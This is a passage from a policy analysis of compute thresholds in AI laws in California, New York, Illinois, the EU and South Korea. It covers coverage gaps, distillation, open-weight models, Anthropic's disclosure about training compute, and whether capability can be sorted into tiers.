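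New York, Illinois and California reserve their main fines for large frontier developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only "where a large frontier developer" breaks the rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same limits and restriction. California's penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers and sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. A frontier developer with modest revenue therefore has duties but faces no civil penalty under these clauses for ignoring them.

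Models below the 10^26 threshold fall almost completely outside the statutes. The term "catastrophic risk" applies only to frontier models, so a smaller model that helped to kill a thousand people would not have created one in the legal sense. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models, but this doesn't extend to companies that make only small models. New York's law has no such clause.

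Fine-tuning leaves another gap in coverage. All three states count the computation used for later modifications, so additional training can bring a model over the threshold. But California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to meet the threshold. A company that uses little computation to remove the safeguards from another firm's frontier model would apparently not qualify, although the result is still a frontier model. SB 1047 had a similar gap.

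Under the New York and Illinois statutes, the new duties add to obligations under other laws and do not replace them. A company therefore can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by showing that its model is below the 10^26 threshold.

### What California did about models behind the frontier

California's legislators deliberately left a coverage gap in SB 53, judging that the danger from uncovered models lay in the future. They said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, could one day "pose significant catastrophic risk", and that new legislation might then be necessary.

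An earlier version of the bill would have made that judgement easier to correct, because it let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns, according to the summary of amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

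An annual review replaced the Attorney General's power. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Any change would require the Legislature to pass a bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out. The department must consider federal and international thresholds and the views of interested parties. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, can be verified by outsiders and let developers know early whether they are covered.

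The review is a limited safeguard because its stated purpose is to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier of development, and the listed factors do not include how dangerous models behind the frontier have become. The department could follow its instructions and recommend a threshold of 10^27, which would exclude models that are now covered. It could also raise the Legislature's own concern about smaller models, since it must consider recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes, but the statute does not require it to address that concern.

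When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities", according to the definition quoted in a Mondaq briefing from that period. The March 2026 amendments removed that clause. A developer can now use a covered model to teach a much smaller one, and the smaller model is uncovered unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

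The clause would have closed only part of the gap. The original act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, so a small company distilling a large company's model would still not have been covered. The clause would mainly have applied to the cheaper versions that leading developers make of their own models. That is still a considerable group, and no other provision in the three states links a model's legal status to the ability it inherited.

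### South Korea's three conditions

The enforcement decree for South Korea's AI Basic Act sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations in total. Some English accounts, including those from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrongly give the figure in operations per second. BSA (2026), a software industry group, explains in comments to the ministry that a system above the threshold must also use state-of-the-art technology and carry a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights before the law's duties apply. The developer of a system that meets all three conditions must manage risks throughout the system's life, prepare for incidents and report the results to the science ministry.

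When South Korea's law came into force in January 2026, the government believed that no model met these criteria for the top tier, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. By Maldonado's account, however, xAI's Grok 3 had crossed 10^26 almost a year earlier. Either officials did not accept that estimate or the two additional conditions excluded the model.

In the EU, a model can enter the upper tier either by its compute or by designation, whereas in South Korea it must satisfy every condition. Suppose one test identifies 60 per cent of dangerous models and another, independent test identifies 50 per cent. A law that accepts either test covers 80 per cent of dangerous models, while a law that requires both covers 30 per cent. If each test also wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless models, the first law burdens 19 per cent of them and the second 1 per cent.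 South Korea and the American states, with their revenue test, have mostly chosen to avoid unnecessary burdens. EU officials have more room to catch exceptions if they use their power to designate models.

Systems outside the top tier can still fall under South Korea's rules for "high-impact" uses. These require a meaningful explanation of the system's results, a plan to protect users and a way for people to intervene, among other duties (Cooley, 2026). According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, one system can be subject to both sets of rules. However, the high-impact tier may cover almost as few systems as the top tier. The Korea Herald reports that the government saw no domestic service that qualified, because it reserved the category for fully automated systems in critical fields. The government also promised at least a year without investigations or penalties, and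 the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000).

The rules may soon change. In March 2026 the ministry set up a study group on improving the law, and BSA, which takes part, expects it to examine whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion. BSA also objects to a draft notice on companies that substantially modify an uncovered system and so make it covered. The modifying company would take on every duty and the original developer would have none, because its model was below the threshold. BSA argues that the modifying company would have to document the whole model despite knowing less than the original developer about how it was built.

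### Three systems under the five laws

The first example is a small program that only ranks job applications. Its developer trained it with 10^20 FLOP, which is below all the compute thresholds. In the EU it is a high-risk system, but the main duties on its provider start in December 2027. The frontier statutes in the three American states don't apply, although Maldonado points to other laws that may, such as amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decisions. South Korea's law includes hiring among its sensitive uses, as the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) reports. If a manager makes the final decision, though, the program would probably not be covered under the government's narrow reading. Where this program gets too little scrutiny, the cause is a late or narrow rule on use, so lowering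 a compute threshold to 10^24 FLOP would not help applicants.

The second system is an open-weight language model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Anyone can download and modify its parameters. In the EU, its provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the licence meets the Act's conditions for open-source models, the provider doesn't have to keep the documentation required for a closed model of the same size. The three states' frontier laws require nothing of the provider. South Korea's safety duties don't apply either, though a service that uses the model must label the content it generates.

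None of these laws requires anyone to test this model for dangerous capabilities before its release. The AI Act treats how a provider distributes a model, and how easily users can remove its safeguards, as factors in systemic risk, but below the threshold openness reduces the provider's duties. This may be sensible for most open models, since documentation rules would burden hobbyists and researchers for little benefit. It is much harder to justify for a model with a dangerous skill, because its developer cannot recall the copies. The Commission could designate such a model, but it would first have to notice it, and the provider has no duty to tell it about a model below 10^25. Of the three systems, this one comes closest to a true coverage gap, and how serious the gap is depends on what models of this size can do.

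The last example is a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP by a start-up with $40 million in annual revenue. At the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler use, the training run alone would cost about $140 million, which investors would have to provide. The EU applies all its systemic-risk duties because a provider's revenue does not affect the classification. In the United States, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but it does not need a safety framework, a summary of its risk assessments or, in Illinois, an auditor. In South Korea, the company meets the compute threshold, so whether the law covers it depends on the two additional conditions.

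The revenue test also looks at the previous calendar year, so if the start-up's revenue rose to $2 billion in 2027, it would become a large frontier developer only on January 1, 2028. Until then, it could spend most of a year selling one of the most powerful models in the world with the duties of a small company. New York's original law would have covered the start-up from the beginning, because it counted the developer's spending on computation. Replacing that test with a revenue test made the state's rules match California's, but it also exempted well-funded companies that do not yet have many customers.

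### Triggers based on the developer or on impact

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group divided possible triggers into four types, based on the developer, the resources used to make the model, the model's abilities, or its effects once in use. It considered compute the best of the resource measures but recommended combining it with others. It was sceptical of general tests of a developer's size, because a large retailer may use AI harmlessly while a tiny laboratory trains a powerful model.

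Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue the opposite in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposing to regulate companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, whatever the size of each model. They argue that many of the risks come from how a company behaves as a whole: how well it guards its research, how it uses models internally before release, and whether its managers respond to warnings. A company can change its models every few weeks, and newer models owe much of their ability to computation after training, but the company's total spending is fairly stable and easy to check. Their trigger would also exempt small businesses.

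Of the three examples, a spending test would probably cover the start-up that the revenue test misses. It could also cover the open-weight model if a major developer had released it. That would go further than the American statutes, which require frameworks for a large developer's frontier models but not for its smaller ones. A spending test would still miss the same open-weight model from a company with modest spending, as well as the hiring program. If small developers can reach dangerous capabilities cheaply, an entity-based law has much the same gap as a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that legislators could add tests based on the model.

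A trigger based on downstream impact depends on how widely people use a system or what harm it has done. The EU's figure of 10,000 business users is already such a trigger, though only as a factor in designation. South Korea uses a similar test for a minor duty, requiring a foreign company to appoint a local representative if it has at least a million daily users in the country or high enough revenue. Such tests can cover a small model that has become important, which no measure of the resources used in training can do.

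The working group thought impact-based triggers promising but difficult to apply. A developer cannot know before release how many people will use its model, so it cannot prepare in the way SB 53's criteria for a good definition call for. Nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model, because people run their own copies. The number of users is also a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, which might take only one person with a downloaded model. It is a better guide to harms that grow with each additional user, such as biased advice or manipulation, but the American frontier statutes mostly do not cover these. California still has to decide which companies SB 53 should cover as it implements the law, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists this among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

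## Which models fall below the threshold and how capable they are

Some of the models that advanced the frontier of AI in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, so the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not treat them as frontier models. In April 2025, only two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and about 30 with more than 10^25, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). A threshold of 10^26 seemed likely to cover only the largest models at first and many more as training runs grew, but developers have not always made their training runs larger.

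### Forecasts of a growing upper tier

Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 has a wide range, but even its low end is far above the 2025 count.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| More than 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI's own forecast is similar, with roughly 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

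Kumar and Manning start with the total computation the world will use for AI and work down to individual models. In Epoch AI's database, total training compute grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023. Another forecaster, working from chip production and data centre construction, expected computation for all AI work to grow 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning give the lower figure three times as much weight, which produces growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They assume developers will spend 40 per cent of this computation on training models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users.

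Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years. In 2023 about 90 per cent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, which used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That was about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for eight models of 1.5 × 10^25 each. The results depend heavily on the size of the largest run, which they let vary between 5 and 50 per cent of the year's total. If one model uses half of all training compute, at most one other can be as large.

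This count of large models differs from the number of covered models. It includes models that developers offer only in China, and image and video generators that may not be general-purpose models under the EU's law. It leaves out models that another company has modified. Epoch AI's database also lists only notable models, such as those with a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million, so it misses some large models and many small ones.

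AI computing power has grown roughly as expected. The forecast's main source assumed that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But developers changed how they used the chips. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before, and at that pace GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI instead used less pre-training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers had also found ways to improve a model with less computation.

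If the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP grew steadily from 2 in April 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028, there would be about ten by now. Outsiders cannot confirm this because most of the leading companies keep their training compute secret.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the company's Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same figure that day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article on the company's website, and added that many of the models used "considerably less". McCandlish also said that recent gains owed much to better algorithms and that a law with 10^26 FLOP as its only test could miss some capable models, according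 to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Under the three state laws, Anthropic doesn't have to publish a report or summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks when it releases a Claude model below the threshold. It may do both anyway. If it trains even one model above the threshold, it remains a large frontier developer and must still keep a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. In the EU, Anthropic has the full systemic-risk duties for any of these models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

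McCandlish and Kaplan did not name the models or say how many make up "most", and their statement covers only released models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage after pre-training in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. It is still unclear whether the figure includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data or to train an older model on which a newer one builds.

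The FLOP is also an ambiguous unit, because an operation counts as one FLOP whether a chip performs it on 16-bit numbers or, faster and less precisely, on 8-bit ones. According to figures from Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the LessWrong discussion, Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in the 8-bit format. Two companies using different formats could therefore run the same chips equally efficiently for the same number of weeks and report FLOP counts that differ more than fourfold.

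Nesov estimates the size of training runs from chip supplies and the prices that companies charge, and the disclosure upset his figures. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens in all. The usual formula then gives

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

His revised guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

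6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A careful outsider first estimated that these models used three times the American threshold of training compute, then revised the estimate to below the threshold after one short statement from the company. Kumar and Manning's method depends on a database that also relies on outside estimates for many closed models, so counts of models above 10^26 may contain similar errors.

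*Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about Anthropic's most powerful line of models, Mythos, gives a guess of about 10^27 operations for Mythos, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* lists 1.3 × 10^27 for a model it describes as "probably Mythos 5". Both estimates could still be right, since "most" leaves room for a few much larger models.

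Anthropic seems to have expected to cross the threshold sooner. According to a correction by the writer Ethan Mollick, quoted in Simon Willison's *Ethan Mollick*, the company told him in February 2025 that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Nearly two years later, most of its new models were still below 10^26.

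A regulator with legal powers could ask for the figures, but the public mostly depends on what companies choose to release. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even this much had a competitive downside. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic showed METR a great deal, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster.

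### Why ability and training compute come apart

The simplest reason is that developers keep finding better methods. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, an ability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

after *t* years. Suppose the fall is threefold a year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, still just above the EU's threshold, and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. A fourfold fall would bring it below the EU's threshold before the end of the second year.

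| Years from now | Threefold fall a year | Fourfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

Both rates are plausible. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports that in early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the yearly fall in the cost of training at "maybe ~4x". Cost differs from computation, because cheaper chips lower the price of a run without reducing the number of operations in it. Nesov guesses that pre-training improvements that became available during 2026 give about a threefold saving. These are judgements by people who follow training closely, and the true rate probably varies from one ability to another.

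Distillation lets a developer spend heavily on one model and release another. At the end of 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but kept it in-house to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and score its answers. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* explains that large models are expensive to run, and that Anthropic was charging $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet. A company has little reason to sell the expensive model if most of its ability can move to the cheaper one.

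Distillation matters for thresholds because the law classifies each model separately. If a teacher model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and its student took 5 × 10^25, American state laws don't cover the student, however much it learned from the teacher. New York's deleted clause on distillation would have dealt with this case. The developer still counts as a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but the model that millions of people use is the uncovered student.

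Reinforcement learning has had an even larger effect on the leading models. Kaplan compared two measurements for a series of models. One was pre-training loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token before any later training, so lower is better. The other was a version of Epoch AI's capability index that Anthropic uses internally, where higher is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

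| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four but scores below o1. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, the score rises from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss. Loss reflects what pre-training achieved, though it does not measure compute directly, so these gains came from something other than better pre-training.

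The statutes count the computation used for reinforcement learning, unlike the computation used to train a teacher model. But reinforcement learning seems to add more ability per operation than further pre-training would have, at least for these models. Under a law that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend, a model's compute total would be almost the same before and after its largest improvement.

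Compute thresholds don't count the computation a model uses to answer questions. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^11. If it reasons for a million tokens about one hard problem, it uses 2 × 10^17 operations, a fifty-millionth of a training run of 10^25. A user can therefore buy much more reasoning on a single question for a tiny fraction of the cost of training. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative rather than measured, and is most plausible for tasks where wrong answers are easy to spot, such as writing a program that must pass a test, because extra attempts help little if nobody can tell which one succeeded.

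### How far behind the downloadable models are

Models whose parameters anyone can download matter most for the coverage gap, because nobody can withdraw them. Their capabilities are close to those of the leading models. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

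The lag is slightly longer in an outside measurement of cyberattack skills, which are closer to what the frontier laws are about. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the top open-weight model in its cyber capabilities index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The two estimates don't conflict, because they measure different abilities.

DeepSeek was further behind American models a year before V4. Amodei judged in early 2025 that the company had come close to matching American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money. The DeepSeek models that the US government has tested fell below the 10^26 threshold.

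Part of this speed comes from learning from American developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. They learn through distillation, by copying efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, by training on the same practice tasks, and by reading researchers' blog posts. This dependence implies that the lag would grow if American companies kept their best models private for longer, which a threshold law could encourage by requiring more tests before release.

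An open-weight model may still be covered, since its developer may have used more than 10^26 operations to train it. But a short lag makes it easier for a model to be both capable and uncovered. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. A developer six months behind could then match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 5.8 × 10^25. The new model would be outside the American laws but well inside the EU's upper tier.

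The lag also limits the threshold's value as an early warning. If tests show that a new closed model can carry out a serious cyberattack, officials may have about half a year before a model with the same skill is free to download, but California reviews its definitions only once a year.

### The dispute over 10^25

McCandlish said Anthropic supported SB 53 and described the law's 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 the company has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers' models. He expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds. He can't be certain without seeing rivals' data, but the proposal would at least cover many models that Anthropic can now release without any duty under the state laws.

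In October 2026, David Sacks, the former White House adviser who has warned that a cutoff at 10^25 would favour rich companies, attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. In a post excerpted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 is still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

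His argument depends largely on the word "eventually", and he has a point. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, as an optimistic rental price implies, a run of 10^25 costs about $7 million, which many start-ups can raise. As chips get cheaper, more start-ups will cross the lower threshold without coming any closer to the frontier. A revenue test would answer most of this objection. If the lower threshold applied only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the main duties in the state laws do, a start-up could train a model of 10^25 without taking on those duties. But the test would also exempt a small company whose model was dangerous.

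Based on Kumar and Manning's numbers, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 seems to have a smaller proportional effect over time. In April 2025, it would have raised the number of models above the threshold from 2 to about 30. At the end of 2028, by their median forecast, it would raise the number from 81 to 165. Large developers that sell in Europe already have to meet the EU's duties for models above 10^25, so they would have less additional work than one might expect from these counts.

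Legislators who lowered the threshold would also have to keep lowering it. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about 2.1 years of progress, and if it falls by a factor of four, about 1.7 years. Legislators would therefore have to cut the threshold again every other year, each time bringing in models further from the frontier.

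Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. This would keep the size of the upper tier stable, with a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. It would not help with the problem that McCandlish described. If Anthropic's largest model did take 1.3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would now be 1.3 × 10^26, slightly higher than the American one, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would still be below it.

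### What compute still predicts

Defenders can fairly reply that these comparisons are between large models, and that compute still separates large models from small ones. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* provides the best recent evidence for this. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compares its models by their loss, a measure of how well they predict text, with lower scores being better. He describes GPT-2 as arguably the first model that could reliably write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step. He says models with a loss below 0.8 have transformed work in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki adds that nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which loss, but that models across the series became much more capable as their predictions improved.

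Pachocki tracks prediction, which depends on better algorithms as well as on compute, so his series supports the defenders only indirectly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the measure hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pre-training. The flat stretch may partly reflect a change in how OpenAI cuts text into tokens. Pre-training began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

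Both sides are right, one about models far below the threshold and the other about models just below it. The hiring program in the earlier example took 10^20 operations, a millionth of the American threshold. Even if the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, closing that gap would take more than twelve years, so a legislator can safely assume that such a program won't help anyone build a weapon. At that rate, however, better methods would close a tenfold gap in about two years. Between models that close in compute, age and later training can matter as much as compute does, and the proposed thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations are only a factor of ten apart.

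Nesov uses similar reasoning to dispute the more pessimistic readings of Anthropic's disclosure. If the company's Fable 5.0 model took 3 × 10^26 operations, he argues, a rival with methods three times better would still need 10^26 to match it. The most capable models would still take a lot of compute, so a threshold could cover them for a while. But within a year of Fable's release, the rival's model would already be at the edge of the American threshold.

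The open-weight model in the earlier example, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, is a factor of 20 below the American threshold. At the threefold annual rate, developers need about two years and nine months to close that gap. The first models above 10^26 FLOP appeared in early 2025, so by late 2027 a model trained with the same compute as the example could match them and still reach the public untested.

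## Whether capability can be sorted into clear tiers

Training compute easily distinguishes a small hiring program from a frontier model, but it is much less useful for distinguishing models whose compute differs by less than a factor of ten. Legislators could instead measure capability directly and base the threshold on that. Critics who say capability cannot be sorted doubt that this would help. They question whether one scale can rank models, whether that scale has natural breaks, and whether a model's place on it predicts a particular harm. These questions are separate, because models could have a clear order without falling into groups, and even clear groups could be a poor guide to which models could help somebody build a weapon.

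### One scale for many abilities

A model that does well on one benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, usually does well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto measured this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), using dozens of openly available models and a handful of common benchmarks. They looked for the weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models, then for the combination that captured the most of what remained, and so on. The first combination, which roughly tracks general ability, accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 per cent. Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), studied 29 models on 27 tasks and also found that three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension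 and core language modelling, explained most of the differences.

Comparing models of very different sizes makes a general factor look stronger. If researchers gave reading and arithmetic tests to children aged 5 to 15, the older children would do better at both, and one factor would explain nearly all the variation in scores. Among ten-year-olds, individual strengths would matter much more. Models just above and just below a legal threshold are closer in size, like the ten-year-olds in age, so their individual strengths would matter more too.

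Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts the idea of general ability to practical use. It combines 41 benchmarks into one score, using item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same numerical scale. Epoch AI gives the formula as

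expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still have very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4:

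| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Because the calculation doesn't use training compute, researchers can use the index to check how well compute predicts capability.

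A single number that fits the data reasonably well may still miss some differences in capability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both. It measures four abilities instead of one. It also cites an Epoch AI essay, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, whose title names a second dimension after Anthropic's Claude models. Models therefore differ from one another in what they are good at, as well as in overall capability.

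The index is weakest for smaller models, which matter most here. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI explained that it prioritises tests of frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". A regulator looking for an unusually capable uncovered model would often have to run the tests first.

### Looking for gaps between models

If models fell into natural tiers, their scores would cluster, with wide gaps between the clusters. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists seven scores that Kaplan published for OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 and 2025: 127, 130, 133, 137, 140, 142.5 and 149. The widest gap is 6.5 points, between OpenAI's o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on the public index, with a 90 per cent interval from 151.5 to 158.4.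 The uncertainty about one well-tested model is about as wide as the largest gap in Kaplan's list. Seven models from two companies are too few to settle the question, but their scores show no sign of tiers.

There is clearer evidence that AI progress has changed speed than that it has jumped. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it studied as over the previous two. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found a sharper change in OpenAI's pre-training loss, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Faster progress takes developers past a given level sooner, but it does not create a gap in capability that would separate one tier from the next. The date of a change in speed may also be imprecise, since Epoch AI looked for a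 single breakpoint and cautions that real accelerations may be gradual.

Individual skills can still appear abruptly. Pachocki recounts that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it upgraded to one with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. The index formula is consistent with such jumps. A gain of about 13 points on the index raises a model's expected ARC-AGI score from 20 per cent to 80 per cent, whereas the same rise on WeirdML takes about 35 points. If a dangerous skill improved as steeply as ARC-AGI scores do, it would seem to arrive all at once even though general ability had risen smoothly.

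Legislators might therefore find a natural boundary for one danger but none for capability in general. Skills differ in difficulty, so a threshold that suits cyberattacks could be far too high or too low for biological weapons.

### Strong at one task, weak at the next

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes current AI abilities as "jagged". Leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in long tasks. A company's AI agents might, for example, succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involve writing code to serve models to users. If a regulator set a capability threshold at 50 per cent, the same agents would be above it on the first kind of work and below it on the second.

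Such figures would not refute a single scale, because the tasks might differ only in difficulty. With a slope of 0.2, a difficulty gap of about 12 index points between the tasks would produce exactly these success rates. A single scale fails only if the models' ranking changes between tasks, with one model ahead on monitoring and another ahead on serving code. A spread like this would still be a reason not to use any one task to represent the rest.

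Unreliability also complicates sorting capability into tiers, because a model that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time. According to *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide on a software engineer's blog, some testers check whether a model succeeds at least once in several tries, while others require it to succeed every time, which is much harder.

Which of these measures should decide a model's tier depends on the harm. A regulator worried about cyberattacks should look at a model's best performance, because an attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds at a step in an attack 10 per cent of the time, and the attacker can try 20 times without being caught, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent, assuming the tries are independent. A regulator worried about hospital patients should look at the model's worst performance, because every patient's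 notes need to be read correctly. On the same assumption, a model that reads a patient's notes correctly 90 per cent of the time will get five patients in a row right only 59 per cent of the time.

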